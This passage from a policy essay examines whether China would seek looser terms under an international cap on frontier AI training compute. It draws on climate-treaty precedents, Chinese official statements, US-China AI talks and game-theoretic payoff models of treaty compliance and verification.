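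**Local governments** have the most to lose after the chipmakers. *Environmental AI Governance* (Roachell, 2026) describes a 2022 national plan that steers new data centres to western and northern regions with cheap wind and solar power, and Inner Mongolia's incentives for pairing data centres with these sources. It also cites a projection that Chinese data centres will use 400 TWh of electricity a year. China wasted nearly that much wind and solar power in six months, so these provinces are eager for large customers. Training suits their remote sites well because, unlike running a chatbot, it doesn't require quick responses to users in Shanghai, so a cap on training could hurt these provinces more than it would hurt the coastal cities.

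Many local governments are investors too. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese authorities created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that the 2017 AI plan redirected this system towards AI. As with coal, officials who have already paid for capacity would press for permission to use it.

**The security services** would lose little from a limit on very large training runs, since face recognition and censorship work with much smaller models. A register of such runs would give them another way to supervise companies. But they would object to foreign inspectors, who might learn what else a data centre was used for.

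**The military** would share that objection. But it would also gain if a cap held back American forces, which can draw on a much larger stock of chips. Whether it supported a cap would depend on how intrusive the inspections were and how far behind Chinese officers thought they were.

The planning commission would matter for an AI cap as it does for coal. It sets renewable-power rules for the big data hubs and blocked the sale of Manus. If the foreign ministry negotiated a cap without the commission's support, China could make a promise that the ministry had little power to enforce.

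### Would a cap favour cheap models and wide use?

If nobody could train larger models, companies would compete more on price, electricity and everyday uses. That might suit China. Its developers have specialised in cheap models, and in 2025 President Xi urged the government to mobilise national resources to spread AI across the economy. In a KPMG survey that Wang cites, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. Wang warns that censorship makes such approval hard to interpret, but people may still use a technology they dislike.

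But running models for many customers also takes chips, and American companies own far more of them than Chinese companies do. Under a cap on training, American companies could use their training chips to serve customers instead. Chinese developers would gain most if customers cared about price and could not tell the best permitted models apart. Sales to foreign businesses would provide evidence of whether this is the case, if the comparison covered models of similar ability and accounted for subsidies. If Chinese models still lost to American ones despite equal quality and lower prices, the cause would be distrust or poor service, which a cap would not fix.

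How Chinese companies use extra chips would be even better evidence. A limit on training would do them little harm if they used most of the chips to serve customers, but putting the chips into larger training runs would show that they still expect to gain from the race. So far the evidence suggests they would choose larger training runs, because when officials said in July 2026 that companies could buy some H200s, the stated purpose was training.

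Political attitudes could change faster than these commercial interests. Singer and Sheehan find that China's leaders loosen their control of AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success in 2025 made them more confident, but the weak economy gave them a reason to keep AI companies growing. They would probably be more receptive to an American proposal for a cap at a time when Chinese models were close to the frontier and the economy no longer needed the investment in data centres.

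## What Chinese officials and scholars say about limits on AI

In public statements on AI governance since 2023, Chinese officials have claimed the same right to develop AI as every other country and called for the United States to end its chip controls. When they ask for help, it is usually for countries much poorer than China. They have generally not asked for a looser or later limit on compute on the grounds that China is a developing country, the argument China has made about emissions.

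### The official texts, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In it, China said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and called for aid to developing countries. China also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to the chip controls.

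The initiative doesn't mention CBDR, and one of its demands is close to the opposite. After three decades of arguing against equal rules on emissions, China asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". The two positions can be reconciled. Equal rules on emissions would have slowed China's late industrialisation. Equal rules on AI would have removed the main international restriction in 2023, the American export controls, which hit China and largely spared American allies. An equal cap set by treaty, however, would restrict Chinese developers too. The initiative is therefore good evidence that China objects to being singled out, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a limit on everyone.

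In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. China proposed it and the United States supported it. The resolution covers only non-military AI, is non-binding and sets no limits. On technology barriers, it only encourages a non-discriminatory business environment, which was mild enough for the United States to accept. In September 2024 China promised ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025.

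The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. It encourages governments to build data centres, power supplies and networks, and to help poorer countries do the same, so it is mainly about expanding compute. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips as an obstacle. An organisation set up to spread AI might also be able to administer a cap, since the International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites.

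### Chinese calls for a slowdown

Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at an event in the US Capitol in April 2026. They called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow its development, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an article in The Economist. Chinese diplomats have also raised the idea of a pause.

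Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, told the magazine that China's stated worries about AI safety are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". China risks little by making such statements, because a pause would set back the leading country more than the one behind it, and a proposal without a threshold or a date commits nobody to anything. Still, if the Chinese government saw every slowdown as an American trick, it would have little reason to suggest one.

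### The replies to Amodei

The closest thing to a test came in September 2026 from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. He published an essay on 12 September arguing for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he accepted that this would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that he asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. (Two months later the American government introduced its rule on rented compute.)

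Amodei's plan reversed the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The United States would slow down while China stayed short of chips, so the United States could keep its lead.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and that all parties should work together. In the remarks quoted, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

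The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. ABC News reports a similar remark, that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry", but as a reply to a US government advisory that accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. The ministry may therefore have been responding to the advisory as much as to Amodei's essay.

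The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, and also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would profit if they fell behind. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. On that view, Beijing has no reason to treat the essay as one businessman's private opinion.

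All these replies accuse Americans of trying to contain China. If China were claiming developmental equity, it would argue that it started later, has far fewer chips per person and still has development needs that AI could meet, and should therefore get a looser limit. If Washington cut off Germany's supply of chips, German officials could repeat nearly everything the Chinese ministries said, but they couldn't ask for special treatment as a developing country. Lifting the controls would answer the charge of containment but would not give China a higher limit than anyone else.

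This test is very limited, however, because nobody had offered China a cap, so its officials had no occasion to ask for a more generous one.

China's security officials have a reason to want limits on American AI. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the day after Amodei's. Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking, which he considered a serious risk to China's infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. A cap that restrained American developers would address the hacking risk, but his accusation suggests he would suspect the motives of those proposing it.

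### A Global South without China

Cai and Guan (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, have proposed something closer to CBDR, though for countries other than China. In *The Differentiated Global South*, they recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries that lack the capacity to regulate AI, much like the grace periods of the ozone treaties. They also want an international fund for these countries and help with access to compute. They argue that taking part in negotiations does little for a government that can't evaluate a model or check what it is buying.

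Cai and Guan define the Global South as countries outside the core of the AI industry, and sort them into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI. Most African Union members put development first, while the Pacific islands depend largely on rules made elsewhere. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are strong enough to seek some autonomy. China hardly fits the definition and isn't among the examples of any type. Cai and Guan group it with the United States and the European Union as "technologically advanced actors".

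The government has not adopted this classification. At the Antalya climate conference four months later, Vice-President Han Zheng still called China a member of the Global South. The Fudan report also puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. Beijing could use this gap to argue that it is behind in AI, but American negotiators would not accept the comparison as a measure of capability because it leaves out much of the state money behind Chinese AI.

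### Why Chinese strategists distrust a stronger partner

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a more technologically advanced country. In the nineteenth century foreign powers forced China to sign what it calls the "unequal treaties", and that history has made officials wary of deals that could slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status.

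China's record on nuclear weapons partly supports him. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, replied that China would be happy to take part if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level. Fu later became ambassador to the UN, where he presented China's AI resolution. If Beijing took the same position on chips, the United States would have to give up about four-fifths of its compute before China joined talks, based on the survey that estimates US compute at five times China's.

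On nuclear testing, though, China accepted the same rule as the United States despite being in a weaker position. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and had far more test data. Neither country has ratified the treaty. A cap on the compute used in a single training run is more like the test ban than a limit on warheads, because it prohibits an activity and lets each side keep what it already has. A freeze on national stocks of chips would come much closer to the second-tier status that Zhao describes.

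### The US–China dialogue

In 2024, American security officials and technical experts met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. This account may well come from the American delegation, but it fits China's public statements.

By September 2026 Beijing seemed to have dropped the condition. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chairs. At a summit in Washington the same month, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November.

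Yeni Şafak reports in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and described its principles as respect, fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials also use this formula for relations with Washington in general, so the mention of reciprocity may not signal a departure from CBDR, which China relies on in the climate talks. The commerce ministry repeated the formula on 1 December in a statement that covered telecommunications and sanctions as well as compute, 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* for the Hong Kong site HK01.

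Both sides described what they wanted from the November round. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It lists three subjects:

- a shared scale for grading AI risks, including a definition of a major one;
- rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to do so;
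- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

Bessent wanted to compare methods of testing models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither agenda included a limit on training runs or chips.

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not authorise major military operations on its own, but neither government has explained how anyone would check this (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The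 Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no specific military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. Both understandings treat the two countries alike, and neither requires China to give up any compute.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. A week later, Guo again criticized export curbs on chips, warning against a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

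American experts had expected little from the dialogue on limits. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a reason in an article by the American broadcaster VOA. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives the United States a lead to protect and China a reason not to stop just before it catches up.

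### Which demands are likely

China would probably begin by demanding an end to the chip controls, or at least to new ones. It has objected to technology barriers since the 2023 initiative, and it now has more compute at stake. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented from data centres abroad and another 7 per cent smuggled. If the United States fully enforced its new rules, China would lose about two-fifths of its expected compute.

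Beijing might settle for less than full removal. The commerce ministry said the November rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own curbs on exporting gallium and other minerals. China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, which makes it harder for Beijing to object to such controls on principle.

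China is almost as likely to demand equality with the United States, but equality could mean several things. In the table, the United States is assumed to have five units of compute and China one.

| Equal terms for | Result |
|---|---|
| The size of a single training run | Both countries have the same ceiling |
| Yearly growth in the national stock | China stays at a fifth of the American level |
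| The maximum national stock | China may build up to the American limit |
| Access to chips | The United States lifts its controls |

China could accept the first of these without contradicting the 2023 initiative. The second is also formally equal, but it would preserve the American lead, and Chinese strategists would probably see it as another unequal treaty.

An exemption for China as a developing country looks least likely, since China presents itself as a supplier of AI to poorer states. China would more plausibly support later deadlines for other developing countries, as Cai and Guan do. If it wanted looser limits for itself, it could argue that American controls had held down its compute, without claiming to be poor.

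What China asks for could depend on the forum. In talks between two governments, the obvious comparison is with the United States, and equal treatment is a natural request. But Beijing would prefer the UN to have the central role in governing AI. There it would negotiate alongside many countries with a good case for lighter duties, and it could ask for lighter duties too, as it has in the climate talks.

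## Where the comparison between emissions and AI compute fails

The climate treaties could leave China without an emissions target for two decades because other countries' cuts still reduced the damage. An AI treaty could work with a similar exemption only if the remaining members' restraint still protected people and those members were willing to let the exempt country gain on them.

### Emission cuts add up, but a cap may be only as strong as its loosest limit

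Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who don't pay for it, a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate contributions $x_i$ can produce the total benefit $X$:

$$X_{\text{summation}} = \sum_i x_i \qquad X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min_i x_i \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max_i x_i$$

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to treaties in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the summation rule, because a tonne emitted anywhere does the same damage. Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because smallpox in one country threatens all the others. A cap on training runs resembles eradication if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

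Many cases lie in between. In a later note, Hirshleifer ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Suppose four countries of equal size are each scored from 0 to 10 on their restraint. Three score 10, and the fourth, which is exempt, scores 2.

| Rule | Weights, smallest contribution first | Protection achieved | Protection without the exemption | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
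| Summation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 32 | 40 | 80% |
| In between | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 10.75 | 18.75 | 57% |
| Weakest link | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 | 20% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the three strict countries could loosen their limits to 2 without losing any protection, so they would have little reason to stay strict. The exempt country does not have to be a great power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a third country could set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

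However, the weakest-link rule also makes an exemption less attractive to the country that gets it. Under summation, the fourth country saves most of the cost and keeps 80 per cent of the protection, but under the weakest-link rule it exposes itself to the same danger as everyone else. Hirshleifer concluded that countries undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than summation goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. If Chinese leaders believed that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be as deadly to China as an American one, they would have little reason to want a looser limit.

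Smallpox eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, and the differences between rich and poor countries affected who paid. According to Barrett, poor countries bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating smallpox at home, and outsiders contributed about $100 million to a programme that now saves the world more than ten times that sum every year. An AI treaty could likewise set one limit for all countries and share the costs unequally. But several governments hope to gain from larger training runs, and none had a similar reason to let smallpox spread among its own people.

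Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's discovery could protect everyone, as one country's polio vaccines did. A richer country could do far more of this research than a poorer one without weakening anyone's protection.

### Compute can give a country power over a rival

More AI compute might give a country better weapons, better hackers and faster research, whereas emitting more carbon dioxide gives it no direct power over its rivals. Two payoff tables show how this difference changes the case for an exemption.

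Suppose A is a rich country and B a developing one. If either restrains itself, A gains 4 and B gains 2, while the country that acts gives up 3. A gains more because it has more to lose. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| Emissions | B cuts | B is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 5, 1 | 1, 2 |
| A does not cut | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off cutting whether or not B does, and exempting B leaves both better off than having no agreement. A could also pay B to cut. B's cut would benefit A by 4 and leave B worse off by 1, after counting B's own benefit, so any payment between 1 and 4 would help both. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund relied on the same kind of difference between rich and poor countries.

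For compute, suppose that whenever only one country restrains itself, power worth 2 shifts to the other. Everything else stays the same.

| Compute | B accepts the cap | B is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the cap | 5, 1 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

A would now rather have no agreement than exempt B. If $b$ is A's benefit from its own restraint, $c$ the cost and $r$ the loss of relative power, A can accept an exemption only while

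$$b - c > r$$

Here $b - c$ is 1, so any shift in power worth more than that rules out the exemption. A common cap would still leave both countries better off than a race, but each could now gain by breaking it, so the agreement would need enforcement. To get an exemption, B would have to pay A, which is the reverse of climate finance. If the weakest-link rule also applied, A's restraint alone would bring no safety, and A's payoff would fall to −5.

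Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a mutual pause in AI development with explicit probabilities. In the baseline example, a country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2, and two racing countries expect to share control equally:

$$\text{both race: } 0.6\,(1 + 0.5 \times 4) - 0.8 = 1.0 \qquad \text{pause alone: } 0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.6$$

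The country therefore prefers racing to pausing alone. If control were worth nothing, racing would yield −0.2 and pausing alone would still yield 0.6, so the country would pause even if its rival didn't. In this example, the preference changes when control is worth about 2.7 times as much as survival without it. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the choice of either value. Anyone who calls a race unavoidable is therefore making an assumption about how much control is worth.

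Countries in the climate talks did worry that their rivals would gain more than them. American senators feared losing factories to China, and Perlo (2025) recalls in *After Paris*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, that the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act" in 2023. But industry relocates slowly, and governments can respond with tariffs. Perlo accepts that the climate dispute never involved security fears as intense as those about AI.

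### AI has two leading states, and one restricts the other's supplies

Nearly 200 parties negotiate over climate, and China bargains as part of a large bloc of developing countries. By contrast, two countries train nearly all of the most capable AI models.

The small number of parties should make a limit easier to enforce. As Barrett explains, a threat to punish cheating works only if the punishment would hurt the cheater and the other parties would carry it out. When there are only two countries, each can promise to stop complying if the other does. In a large group, abandoning the agreement to punish one member hurts everyone who stayed, so the others usually carry on, as most Kyoto members did after the United States refused to join. With only two parties, China would have much more reason to fear that breaking a cap would end the agreement.

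China would want export-controlled chips in return for a cap, and those chips would make the cap harder to enforce, whereas selling China solar equipment never made it easier to cheat on an emissions target. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it had been making most of its progress by learning from the leader. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

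The country with more chips might instead carry the heavier duty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company develops a system able to do almost all remote work. China fears the consequences and threatens nuclear war, and the two governments agree to slow American development. Inspectors watch mainly the United States, which has about 80 per cent of the chips, and China may receive older models or a share of the economic gains. This resembles the Kyoto Protocol, under which the leading economies accepted limits first. But in this scenario the United States agrees only under threat of war, and China's duty is lighter because it has fewer chips, not because it is poorer.

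### Climate negotiators had decades

It took twenty-one annual UN climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Emission limits tend to become easier to keep as clean equipment gets cheaper, while a pause in AI training would become harder to keep if both countries went on buying chips.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed training on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so inspectors would have less time to catch it. In the baseline example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower also matches the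 leader's safety research, that point comes at 25.5 months.

These dates illustrate a plausible mechanism and are not forecasts. The mechanism suggests that a cap on training should come with a limit on chip stocks.

An AI agreement would also need different withdrawal terms from the Paris Agreement, which requires a year's notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. During a longer notice period, a country outside the treaty might build enough capacity to overtake members still bound by it.

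Diplomacy can move quickly after a shock. McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and had drafts to work from.

### Clean energy can replace coal, but nothing yet replaces frontier training

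Electricity from a solar panel runs a factory as well as electricity from coal, and it is often cheaper. Barrett recommended climate agreements about technologies partly for this reason. Once enough countries adopt a new technology, others may follow out of self-interest, without enforcement. China's solar and battery makers have since shown how profitable replacements for fossil fuels can be.

Developers under a compute cap could turn to better data and more efficient algorithms, and Finke expects AI to keep improving this way. But an algorithm that produces the same dangerous ability with less compute reduces the need for chips without reducing the danger. A real substitute would provide the medical and economic benefits of a more capable model without the risk. Some researchers hope to build AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, but nobody has done this for a frontier model.

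The ozone treaty offers some hope that a compute cap could reward safer kinds of AI. When governments signed the treaty in 1987, manufacturers had no commercial replacement for many uses of CFCs, and the coming restrictions gave them a reason to develop one. But chemists knew which property of CFCs they had to remove, while AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a very capable system is safe.

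### Governments disagree about what AI might do

Perlo argues that uncertainty is no excuse for waiting, since governments met to strengthen the climate treaty in 1995, several years before the scientific consensus became very strong. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, described wider disagreement about AI's risks in January 2025. Some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

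Perlo is right that governments can begin before the science is settled, but in 1995 they already agreed on which gases to measure and that those gases warm the climate. Finke points out that governments could agree to limit AI for different reasons, including loss of control, engineered pandemics, military imbalance and unemployment. They might sign without agreeing on the reason, and then disagree over when to lift the limit. Better safeguards in the models might satisfy Washington if it mainly feared that terrorists would build a pathogen, but would do nothing for Beijing if it mainly feared American military superiority.

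This disagreement also undermines CBDR itself, because governments can't measure each country's contribution to a problem until they agree on what the problem is.

### What still holds

China's reasons for protecting growth apply to AI at least as strongly as they did to coal. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, published at the University of California, San Diego, says Beijing sees technological development as central to the regime's legitimacy. A limit that seemed to keep China permanently second would threaten that legitimacy, even if it barely reduced income.

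Distrust of inspection probably carries over to AI compute too, in a stronger form. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn. If Beijing or Washington cared much about those secrets, a cap would be harder to sustain than in the model.

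The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents fits China's preference for setting its own duties. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then agree on which incidents to share. Each could therefore write most of its own rules, as under the Paris Agreement, and neither would have to limit its compute.

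A coalition of developing countries could still support China at the UN. It could also matter after a bilateral deal, because the United States and China would need other countries' consent to prevent compute havens. With China's support, those countries could ask for money or model access in return.

### Whether to seek a limit with China

Western analysts disagree about whether a US–China limit is possible and whether Washington should want one. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, argues that China won't accept an effective agreement while it believes it can catch up. He puts the American lead at eight months. In his view, Washington could loosen its export controls, tighten them, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He favours tightening them, which he thinks could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.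 China might then welcome even modest limits on American AI.

McGuire's diagnosis is convincing, and a longer American lead would give Washington more time to respond to cheating. But he explains only why China would sign, not why the United States would limit itself when a two-year lead would give it less reason to. He also calls any agreement today impossible to verify, yet expects China to comply later because superior American models would help to detect cheating. He offers no evidence that these models could reveal what was happening inside a closed data centre.

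More pressure could also be dangerous. The Cairo Review's essay warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage using chips made there. McGuire himself seems to expect little soon. VOA reports that after the September summit, he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to hold talks with China but sign no agreement. It cites two treaties as warnings. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and built warships freely, after the other members had planned their navies around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

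The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan demanded equality before giving notice in 1934 that it would leave. A freeze on today's chip stocks would give China even worse terms, with one unit for every five in the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty without inspections.

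R Street also says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability. But most of the published drafts count operations or chips, which are easier to compare, although better algorithms gradually weaken any such measure. R Street's advice against signing is sensible for a cap so low that a hidden warehouse could break it, but weaker for a much higher cap that only a huge site could break. R Street also weighs only the danger of being overtaken, not the danger of an uncontrolled race.

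Andrade is more hopeful in his China Focus essay. He argues that American tariffs and export controls failed because tens of thousands of companies could reroute their trade, whereas only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier of AI, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name. He expects this chance to disappear as companies sell models in more countries and publish versions that anyone can download.

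Having few developers does make rules easier to administer, but it doesn't give either government a reason to accept a limit. The two dozen are also only the frontier developers, and a cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP would reach many more. Andrade's argument works better for shared tests and a warning channel, which are most of what he proposes. But he underrates the climate record when he describes the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. Their 2014 joint climate announcement contained national emission targets and prepared the way for the Paris Agreement.

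Perlo draws on that record and wants governments to start talks on binding AI agreements soon. He blames Kyoto's failure partly on negotiators who ignored what American politicians would accept. The criticism is fair, but it makes a looser cap for China harder to defend. His most useful suggestion is to have a text ready before a severe risk becomes concrete. Governments might accept a common limit in the months after a serious accident, but if they started work only then, they would have little time to decide how to count chips or inspect data centres.
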